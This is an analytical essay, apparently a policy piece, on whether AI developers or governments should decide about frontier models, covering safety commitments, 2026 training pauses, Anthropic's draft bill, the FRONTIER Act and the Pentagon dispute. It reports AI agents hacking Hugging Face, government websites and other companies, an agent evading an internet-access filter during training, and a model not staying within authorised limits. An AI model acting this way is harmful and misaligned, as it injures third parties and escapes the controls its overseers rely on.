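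A sincere mission probably makes a company care more about the harm it might do, but it can also strengthen the wish to be first, as Coxon said of Anthropic. People who think no rival would be as responsible have a moral reason to hurry as well as a financial one. This makes it hard to say how much a mission reduces bias overall, and a company's actions when caution conflicts with its interests are better evidence than its stated aims.

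### Where the rule can mislead

The rule treats too much testing and too little as equally bad, which is unreasonable if too little could cause a catastrophe. Suppose the developer from the first table always errs by exactly 2 months, half the time in each direction. With its bias of 3, it gives a model either 5 months or 1 month too little testing. The original regulator errs by 4 months in the same way and wants 1 month too much, so it gives either 5 months too much or 3 too little. If the loss from too little testing counts double, the developer's loss becomes 26 and the regulator's 21.5, which makes the regulator the better choice. If delay does more harm than too little testing, as it might for a model that finds new drugs, the developer's advantage grows.

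Squaring may also give too little weight to the largest harms. A mistake that kills a billion people cannot be corrected, and it isn't obvious that any number of good decisions elsewhere would make up for it. In such cases the average loss matters less than the chance of the worst outcome. This counts against both a biased developer and an ignorant regulator that might approve a dangerous model by mistake.

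The rule also assumes a single best decision, but economists can't calculate anyone's bias until somebody has chosen the goal. Ruth and Omar agreed on all the facts about a model but disagreed about releasing it, so a developer that did exactly what Ruth wanted would have no bias by her standards and a large one by Omar's.

Knowledge and bias are also harder to separate than the formula suggests. Staff whose shares would gain value from a release may look less carefully for problems, in which case the company's bias also makes its errors larger. Something similar can happen in a government department whose minister has already promised a ban.

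The regulator's bias of 1 was an assumption, and it could be much larger. Officials have a reason to be too strict, because the public blames them more readily for disasters than for late products, but also a reason to be too lax if their government wants its companies to stay ahead of China. If the regulator's bias were 3, like the developer's, its loss would be 25, and hiring testers would reduce it only to 18. The developer's loss would still be lower, at 13. To do better, a regulator needs some protection from political pressure as well as more staff.

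## Checking how developers have used their freedom to decide

A developer's conduct can be evidence of its benevolence or integrity, though its expertise is not. The best evidence is an action that a company interested only in profit would not have taken.

Promises are therefore most worth checking once they have become hard to keep. It also matters whether a company published bad news about itself before anyone else did. A company that asks for strict laws in public should ask legislators for much the same laws in private.

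The timing of a slowdown matters too. After a public disaster, even a selfish company has good reason to slow down, because its customers and the government are watching. A company that slows down before anything has gone wrong usually has less to gain from it.

### Voluntary promises

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect their models from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on their disclosures about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. Eleven of the companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the internal numbers a thief would need to copy a model.

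A company that scored zero might still protect its weights well and say little about it. But a promise that outsiders cannot check gives them little reason to trust the company.

The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, so the companies could fairly say it grades harshly. The grades also predate the incidents and pauses of 2026.

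Anthropic's best-known promise was to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework (a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a threshold is reached). In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise and rewrote the policy around safety roadmaps and risk reports. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

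Mowshowitz reports on his blog, thezvi, that Amodei later defended the change as necessary for flexibility. His defense has some merit, because a company writing rules years in advance can't foresee every model. The condition about a lead also fits the old worry that a careless company will overtake a careful one that stops alone.

However, a developer with a close competitor has more to lose by pausing. Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If a few months is not a significant lead, the new policy would almost never oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is.

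Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, also criticises Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework". He says it is weaker than the scaling policy and contains nothing binding about models the company uses internally, which are the models outsiders know least about. Amodei again defends the need for flexibility, which is as useful to a company whose intentions have changed as to one with good intentions.

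### Who disclosed bad news, and when

OpenAI was slow to notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but it told the public the day after it worked this out.

KTVU reports that Anthropic discovered Claude's attacks on three organisations by reviewing 141,000 test runs, and that the company declined to name the victims. The review came late, but Anthropic did at least check its own records for problems.

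Google handled its disclosure less well. It reported on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked. In one case the model guessed passwords, and in the other two it found login details in a public repository. Google either knew about the break-ins for months without disclosing them or did not know what its model had done in its own security test.

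Sometimes outsiders find the problem first. Transluce, an AI evaluation lab, revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had hacked US and Australian government websites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*.

A company can also disclose an incident and play it down. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that a misconfigured test, rather than misaligned goals, best explained its models' hacking, but it later retracted this. Amodei has since agreed that the company could have handled the letter better. In August, when Meta's Muse model hacked another company, Meta similarly said that a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular, a security startup, had let the model reach the internet. That explains how the model reached the internet, but not why it then hacked the company.

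Counting disclosures would be a poor way to rank these companies, because a company that searches its records thoroughly will probably have more to disclose than one that doesn't.

### Pauses and delays

Developers have delayed several models and training runs in 2026, and some of these decisions are better evidence of restraint than others:

| Decision | What came before it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic limits access to Mythos, February to June | Concern about its hacking ability |
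| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, August | The Hugging Face breach |
| OpenAI pauses more training, September | Further misbehaviour by its agents |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Bad results in internal tests |
| Anthropic delays training its next model, November | No specific incident, according to Amodei |

Mythos is Amodei's best example of early caution. In his reply to Calvin, he says that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against misuse for hacking. Until then, it offered them only to selected partners, so that those partners could work on their defences. He thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting.

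Amodei also mentions the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. They block so many legitimate requests that biologists joke about them, and some competitors advertise their looser rules. This is fairly good evidence because Anthropic accepts the disadvantage every day, and any biologist who uses Claude can see it.

OpenAI's two training pauses both came after something had gone wrong. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). By then it had known for more than five weeks that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

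The September pause was broader. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On either account, OpenAI was reacting to something its agents had already done, though pausing was still much better than learning about a fault and carrying on.

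GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but shelved it after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). KTVU adds that OpenAI's own researchers had voiced concerns. The decision followed a summer of incidents, so OpenAI already had reason to protect its reputation. But this model had not reached the public, and outsiders might not have discovered its problems until after the release, so damage control is unlikely to be the only reason OpenAI gave up an expected product.

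No specific incident triggered Anthropic's six-week training delay, but it was not unprompted. Anthropic had disclosed hacking by its own models in July, and its critics had published *The MisAnthropic Statement* twelve days before the delay. The company is using the time to better protect its model weights and move technical staff to safety work. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

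Amodei calls six weeks substantial in such a close race. However, METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that made no progress for six weeks would still achieve in a year what used to take about 92 weeks.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day the delay was announced, WPXI reports. The delay may not have caused the rise, but the rise makes the delay look less like a sacrifice. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, had suggested in September that the companies' calls for caution were partly meant to please investors.

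Along with that decision, the company has paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause may be the costlier of the two decisions. Until then, the company had kept releasing new models, including updates to Mythos and Fable.

Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days after training an advanced model before using it for research on later ones. Amodei wants a law that would require 60 to 90 days, as the Greek outlet InfoCom points out. The company would therefore accept a much longer wait if its rivals had to wait too, which is a fairly good indication of how much competition affects its caution.

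Anthropic's rewritten scaling policy doesn't seem to have required a delay, since the company doesn't have a long lead. By delaying, Anthropic behaved better than its rules required, but nobody could have forced it to delay or can force it to do so again.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Developers also try to influence the laws that would limit them. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describe how it would work:

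1. Developers of the most powerful models would test them for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department.
2. Outside evaluators would register with the department and regularly check each developer. The developer could pay them, provided that the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.
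3. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.
4. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency could suspend it.
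5. The law would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. This is called preemption.

The harm threshold is high. If tests suggested that a model would help criminals steal $800 million from banks, the government could not use this law to block it. Fraud without a cyberattack would not count, however large the losses. The Hugging Face breach would not have met the threshold either, as Mowshowitz complains in his post on Anthropic's defence of the bill (thezvi). OpenAI would have had to report the breach, though, because the draft requires a report when a model breaks out and gains access to outside systems.

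The draft's instructions to the judge make it even harder to block a model. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

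This is a strange arrangement for anyone who thinks experts should have more influence. The evaluators would have tested the model, and the department could hire people who understand the tests, but the judge, who probably knows least, would have to assess the evidence from scratch. The developer's lawyers could argue over each technical finding while the model stayed in use.

### The FRONTIER Act

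The main rival to Anthropic's draft is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. The two bills use the same figures for catastrophic harm, but they differ in who can act and how quickly:

| | Anthropic's October draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who can suspend a model | A judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
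| Who checks the largest developers | Evaluators that register and certify themselves | Evaluators that the department licenses |
| Can the department set standards for evaluators? | No | Yes |
| State laws on disclosure, audits and incidents | Overridden | New obligations barred |
| Can states suspend a model over catastrophic risk? | No | The bill has no similar ban |

The FRONTIER Act would require annual audits of large developers. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need continuing checks by licensed evaluators, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter amuseonx. The article warns that if only a few evaluators qualify, the shortage could hold up new products as effectively as a ban.

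Licensing addresses a problem with letting companies pay their own evaluators. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome checks at the lowest price. Even if Anthropic chose a strict evaluator, a less careful rival could choose a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke the licence of an evaluator whose work proved unreliable.

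Anthropic's draft is better in some respects. Hashim praises its provisions on security and on AI that automates AI research, and Bullock thinks it gives evaluators better access to information. The nonprofit Fathom (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act but wants it to give the government more ways to make a company fix its safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

On 19 November, Trahan proposed revisions to fill that gap. They would let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). They would also turn the federal rules into a minimum standard, so stricter state laws would remain in force. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

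### How Anthropic answered its critics

Mowshowitz found the draft unacceptable. He wrote on thezvi that Anthropic seemed to worry more that the government would enforce rules against it than that the government could not enforce rules against everyone. Because the bill would override state laws, he was not sure that passing it would be safer than doing nothing.

Calvin was "viscerally angry" about combining a weak federal power to block models with a ban on states blocking them. Eight states were already suing OpenAI and asking for a halt to its testing of advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. A law that stopped state courts from suspending models might have made that request pointless.

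Bullock partly defended the draft, calling it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He also suggested a legitimate reason for the weakness, since a president who disliked a company could abuse a power to shut down models immediately. Anthropic had grounds for that fear because the US government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

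But fear of abuse does not justify everything in the draft. The FRONTIER Act lets the government act first and provides for review afterwards, which would also give a company some protection. Even if a judge had to approve every order, Congress could tell the judge to weigh the danger of delay as well as the cost to the developer.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's public June proposals into legal language and did not contain everything the company wanted. He said the harm threshold came from California law and would not free companies from liability. He defended a meaningful role for the courts, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He said Anthropic would revise the preemption wording to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's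 ability to shut down a model. The company was also looking for ways to stop developers from choosing whichever evaluator is most lenient.

Anthropic's private lobbying therefore only partly matched its public statements. Amodei had publicly asked for a power to block models, and the draft contained one. But in June the company had said that Congress should not override state law without a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures Anthropic was proposing. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained that the draft was weaker than those proposals and, in places, than existing state laws. Anthropic had backed one of those laws, California's SB 53, in 2025, and Amodei says it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

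Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. In his essay of 30 November, he moved closer to the critics' position on several points. InfoCom reports that he asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed, testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules.

These are real concessions, but they came after the politics had changed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House. Trahan had also proposed her own floor eleven days before Amodei's essay. The criticism may have persuaded Amodei, or he may have concluded that the new Congress would not pass the old version. The next bill Anthropic sends to legislators will be better evidence than the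 essay.

### What OpenAI, Google and Meta have asked for

OpenAI's lobbyists have backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, according to a Washington Examiner report that amuseonx relays. If so, OpenAI supported parts of a bill that most of these critics thought stronger than Anthropic's, though Anthropic has the better reputation for caution. The Act's most demanding checks would fall on large developers like OpenAI, whereas critics often suspect such companies of wanting rules that burden smaller rivals.

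OpenAI and Anthropic also helped shape state legislation in New York and Illinois. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls this approach "reverse federalism". Similar state laws can create a national standard before Congress acts. This may produce laws sooner, but it also lets developers influence the rules twice, first in the states and then in a federal bill modelled on the state laws.

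Conrad Stosz, who used to lead CAISI, noted in September that the companies were promising to define their own audits and choose their own evaluators, rather than asking for more oversight by that agency. Stosz now works for Transluce, which would benefit from strict independent testing, but his point was fair when he made it. Amodei's November proposal for mandatory government or licensed testing partly addresses it.

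Amodei's plan is more detailed and sets more explicit limits than the plans of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, a stricter California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

Google and Meta also belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants one national rulebook for AI. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. The group claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses adopt AI. A trade group's position is weaker evidence than a company's own, because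 members can disagree with it.

Meta's political spending is easier to interpret. The company put $65 million into the midterm elections, which Mowshowitz describes as money against regulation, and then took back $25 million. It may have softened its view of regulation or just decided that the spending was ineffective.

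## Checking how governments have used their powers over AI

Governments deserve the same scrutiny as developers. A government shows good faith most convincingly when it follows a rule that stops it from doing what it wants, or treats a critic as fairly as a supporter. By that standard, the US federal government did badly in 2026. Some American states and the European Union did better, though their task was easier.

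### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

At the start of 2026, Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. Its terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which can kill without a person's approval. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful use", and the company refused. According to PauseAI's *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole*, officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

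On 27 February, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might tamper with government systems. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. No American company had received the label before, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

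The government had a reasonable concern. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that officials who answer to the president and the public must decide how to fight a war. A supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a danger even if it intends no harm.

Anthropic could claim expertise for only one of its two limits. It probably knows better than military commanders how often Claude makes mistakes, which matters greatly if Claude is choosing targets. But training models gives it no expertise on whether the state should watch its citizens. On surveillance, Anthropic was taking a political position and using a contract to set a limit that Congress had not set. PauseAI quotes Amodei as saying that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, because the law has not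 caught up.

Even Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI elsewhere. The harder thing to defend is barring contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results:

| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
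| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon retaliate against Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by 2 to 1 (25 September) |

Fortune (2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin in California found the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. The majority on a federal court in Washington held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant.

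That reading is very broad. National Law Review points out that it would let officials label a software company a risk merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that the government could do the same to any contractor that enforces a restriction officials dislike. The government also had less evidence by then, having dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the Pentagon's version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

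The Washington majority had a fair point on retaliation, since the Pentagon had done business with Anthropic through years of public advocacy. Yet the rest of the administration did not act as though the company were dangerous. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that while the administration was defending the label in court, it was also working to give more agencies access to Mythos, and the National Security Agency was using the model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. The article discloses that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic. Officials may have had no substitute as good, but that is hard to reconcile with the claim that they had to remove Claude urgently.

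On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and it says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

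### The June suspension

The Commerce Department controls exports that could threaten national security. On 12 June 2026 it placed export controls on Mythos and on Fable 5, a version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable entirely, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026).

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), Anthropic had shown officials the model before its release and worked with them to reduce the risks. The government said it acted because it had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the supposed jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read some code and point out its security flaws. The company added that other companies' models do this every day and that people who defend computer systems need it (Saunders, *The Week Washington Found the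 Off-Switch on Mythos and Fable*).

The public had no good way to settle this technical disagreement. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak harmless, and the government was vague. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited "significant progress" on unspecified risks when he partly restored access to Mythos on 26 June.

The controls ended on 30 June after negotiations. Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing future models, and report malicious activity. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* concludes that the department "strong-armed" the company into changing its safety protocols.

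The worry about hacking was reasonable, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than a month after the controls began. Lutnick's terms also look sensible, and a competent agency might have asked for the same ones. But such an agency would have said beforehand what made a model too dangerous, and applied that standard to every company. Foreign governments also had no warning. Chatham House reports that the EU lost access to Mythos under the controls just after negotiating it.

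In other cases, the White House used less formal pressure. In the spring it opposed Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos to about 120 companies instead of about 50. It had no specific power to forbid this, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, so Anthropic could in theory have ignored it. In June, the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, then relented within weeks. It later said that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release of a model, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). That may be literally true, but OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its newest product, so it had good reason to comply even without a written order.

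The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that by late June, AI executives who had donated to Trump in the hope of deregulation were asking for formal rules. They knew far more about AI than the officials did, but that knowledge had not protected them.

### Presidential regulation

*Presidential Regulation* (Meyer and Sitaraman, 2025) describes presidents using their own powers to regulate the economy in ways Congress did not explicitly contemplate. The paper appeared before the June suspension, and its examples include Joe Biden's rules for AI developers and several of Trump's tariffs.

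Presidents like this method because it is easy. Congress has given them very broad powers, especially for emergencies, and courts review presidential orders less strictly than agency rules. Presidents also do not have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires agencies to publish proposed rules and consider public comments. Meanwhile, polarisation has made it hard for Congress to pass laws, and judges have become more willing to strike down agency actions.

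Meyer and Sitaraman conclude that the resulting rules are less transparent, less accountable and less stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. They reject the argument that a president's orders are democratic because the whole nation elects him. Legislators from all over the country have to compromise with each other, whereas a president chooses which experts and interest groups to hear, according to a review of the article in Jotwell.

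US AI policy has been unstable. Biden ordered developers to test powerful models and share the results with the government, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. By May 2026, Trump's own officials were considering government review of new models.

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) applies the term to the June suspension. The term fits imperfectly because a department issued the controls under an existing law. But Congress has exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions for court review, so the effect was similar.

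Presidential regulation answers the complaint that governments are too slow. The Commerce Department acted on Fable within days of its release, which no legislature could have done. That speed is an advantage in an emergency, provided that somebody checks the decision soon afterwards.

### What Congress has not done

Congress could replace these improvised controls with a law, but it has not yet passed one for frontier models. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft are still proposals.

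Republicans in Congress have instead tried several times to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That November, Republicans tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, as the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) describes, and failed again. Trump then ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws and tied some federal funding to the issue, according to Lawfare. In March 2026 the White House proposed a national framework. Tech Policy Press' *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless* argues that the framework would override most state AI laws while adding little federal protection.

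Ramzanali and Lenhart see an old pattern here. In 1974 Congress passed a privacy law that covered only federal agencies. In 1988 it protected video rental records after a reporter obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee. It has never passed a general privacy law for companies, so regulators have had to stretch older laws to cover the internet. This record is probably a better reason to doubt governments than anything Hegseth did, because it spans many Congresses and both parties. Anyone who wants a federal regulator to replace company discretion needs a reason to expect the next Congress to create one.

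### Rules that companies can read in advance

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, as Ramzanali and Lenhart explain. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements but takes effect only on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It is too early to judge how New York will enforce it.

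Legislators debated these laws in public, and the laws apply to every company above a stated size. The laws also make voluntary promises partly enforceable. In California, a developer that publishes a safety framework and then ignores it can be fined up to $1 million per violation. That is a trivial sum for Anthropic or OpenAI, though a public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might hurt it more.

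The states kept their aims modest. Neither law requires a developer to get permission before a release, and officials still rely on companies to report their own mistakes. SB 53 generally counts an incident as critical only if it causes death, injury or a catastrophe, although it also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. A model that hacked another company without physically hurting anyone might therefore not count.

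The EU has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its first requests for information were a sensible start, but a harder test will come when a company refuses to answer or a model looks dangerous. Providers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the scope of this duty is uncertain because it depends on the definition of a serious incident. The AI Act defines such an incident by the harm it causes, so a near miss may go unreported in Europe as well.

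Older laws also cover AI. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (a US consumer protection and competition agency) from 2021 to 2025, points to product liability law for defective or dangerous goods, tort law for negligence, and consumer protection law for companies that injure people by failing to take adequate precautions. Several judges have let such cases against AI companies go beyond the first stage.

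Officials need less expertise for these lawsuits than for a licensing scheme. The people suing can make a company hand over internal documents, and both sides can bring experts for the court to question. Khan's example is Meta, which began its own oversight initiatives around 2018. Jury trials later revealed that it had concealed evidence that its products seriously harmed children and teenagers.

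But that took almost a decade to come out, and a lawsuit about an AI catastrophe might be too late to help anyone. Khan also wants mandatory testing and independent supervision, but she concedes that American courts are often lenient with companies, that Congress struggles to pass even popular bills, and that the executive has stopped enforcing laws against wealthy interests. Her view that democratic government can manage AI therefore depends on first reforming much of that government.

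### Regulatory capture

Even a well-written law can end up serving the industry it covers. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that this is the normal result. A rule that raises a price slightly costs each customer very little, so few customers pay attention to it, while the handful of companies that gain have good reason to lobby. Stigler studied the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits because trucks competed with them, and farmers who used trucks wanted high ones. The limits tended to be higher in states where farms had more trucks.

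On Stigler's theory, a company may want strict rules if they keep rivals out. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, has accused safety advocates of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", Platformer reports. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Don’t let government pick winners and losers on AI* (2026) accuses Anthropic of seeking regulation to protect its position. That is possible, since Anthropic can afford auditors that a start-up cannot. But the main duties in SB 53, which Anthropic supported, fall only on large developers. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. The head of such a large company would be unlikely to oppose a regulator that mainly protected large companies.

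*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts, whose main fears included weak regulation and no regulation at all. Fifteen described companies influencing what policymakers discuss, and nine mentioned companies managing the information that policymakers receive. The interviews show what experts believe, not whether the lobbying worked. TIME came closer to direct evidence in 2023, when it reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act and that some of the company's suggestions appeared in the final text. Legislators may still have adopted those suggestions because they thought they were good.

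Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006) surveys the economic research, much of which concerns information. In a model Laffont and Tirole published in 1991, an agency learns something about a company that legislators don't know. The company gains if officials keep quiet, so it is willing to reward them, perhaps with the prospect of a job. If legislators could easily learn the same fact from someone else, the company would have no reason to reward officials for their silence.

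With AI, a government agency may depend on developers for the facts. Britain's AISI gets early access to models because developers allow it, and it could lose access to the next one if it publishes a harsh report. A federal employee who could double her salary at a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Officials can also be captured without any reward or threat. If they hear about a risk only from a company's engineers, they may come to see it as the engineers do.

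The risk that the industry would soon capture an AI regulator is a strange reason to go without one. Capture is bad because the regulator then decides as the companies would like, and without a regulator the companies decide directly. The risk is a better argument for giving the public its own testers and a legal right to examine models, so that officials can disagree with a company without losing their only source of knowledge.

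### Whether the law can restrain officials

Most critics of the administration's behaviour do not conclude that companies should be left alone. Tech Policy Press, for example, called on Congress to pass a new law in response to the Anthropic ban. A good law would define what makes a model too dangerous, require officials to give reasons, and let a judge review their decision quickly. Lutnick would then have had to name the risk in Fable and explain why other models with the same ability could stay on sale.

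The Pentagon dispute shows how legal limits can fail. Two statutes restricted what Hegseth could do, but he needed loose wording in only one of them to act. The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the ban while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court was unwilling to manage how the military obtained AI during a war and saw only a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company. Judge Lin's final ruling came almost six months after the designation. The June suspension lasted only 18 days, but the government got its concessions in that time.

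Governments sometimes accept new limits after a scandal. When leaks in 2013 revealed the extent of American surveillance, the Obama administration declassified many records, appointed independent experts to review the programmes and added safeguards in 2014, according to Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*. But the public would not have known what to object to without the leaks, and a later president can revoke safeguards set by directive.

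People who fear what a state might do with superintelligence have a deeper worry, which is that a government might be able to ignore the courts. Courts can restrain officials partly because soldiers, police officers and civil servants might refuse to carry out an illegal order. If AI systems did those people's jobs, that restraint might be lost, and no statute could fully remove the danger.

Company discretion would not remove the risk of governments misusing AI. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI made its own deal to supply classified networks. PauseAI reports that OpenAI announced a clause against domestic surveillance only after protests and a boycott. A legal ban on mass surveillance would have applied regardless of which company the Pentagon chose.

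Still, Anthropic's refusal made the Pentagon's demand public, and OpenAI's terms improved because of the backlash. This is a good reason to let companies refuse government work they think is wrong, and to protect them from punishment when they do. But a right to refuse work is much narrower than a right to decide which dangerous models to release to everyone else.

### Who can be removed, sued or overruled

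Developers and governments both make mistakes and abuse their power, so it matters who can correct them:

| Decider | Who can remove them | Who can sue | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
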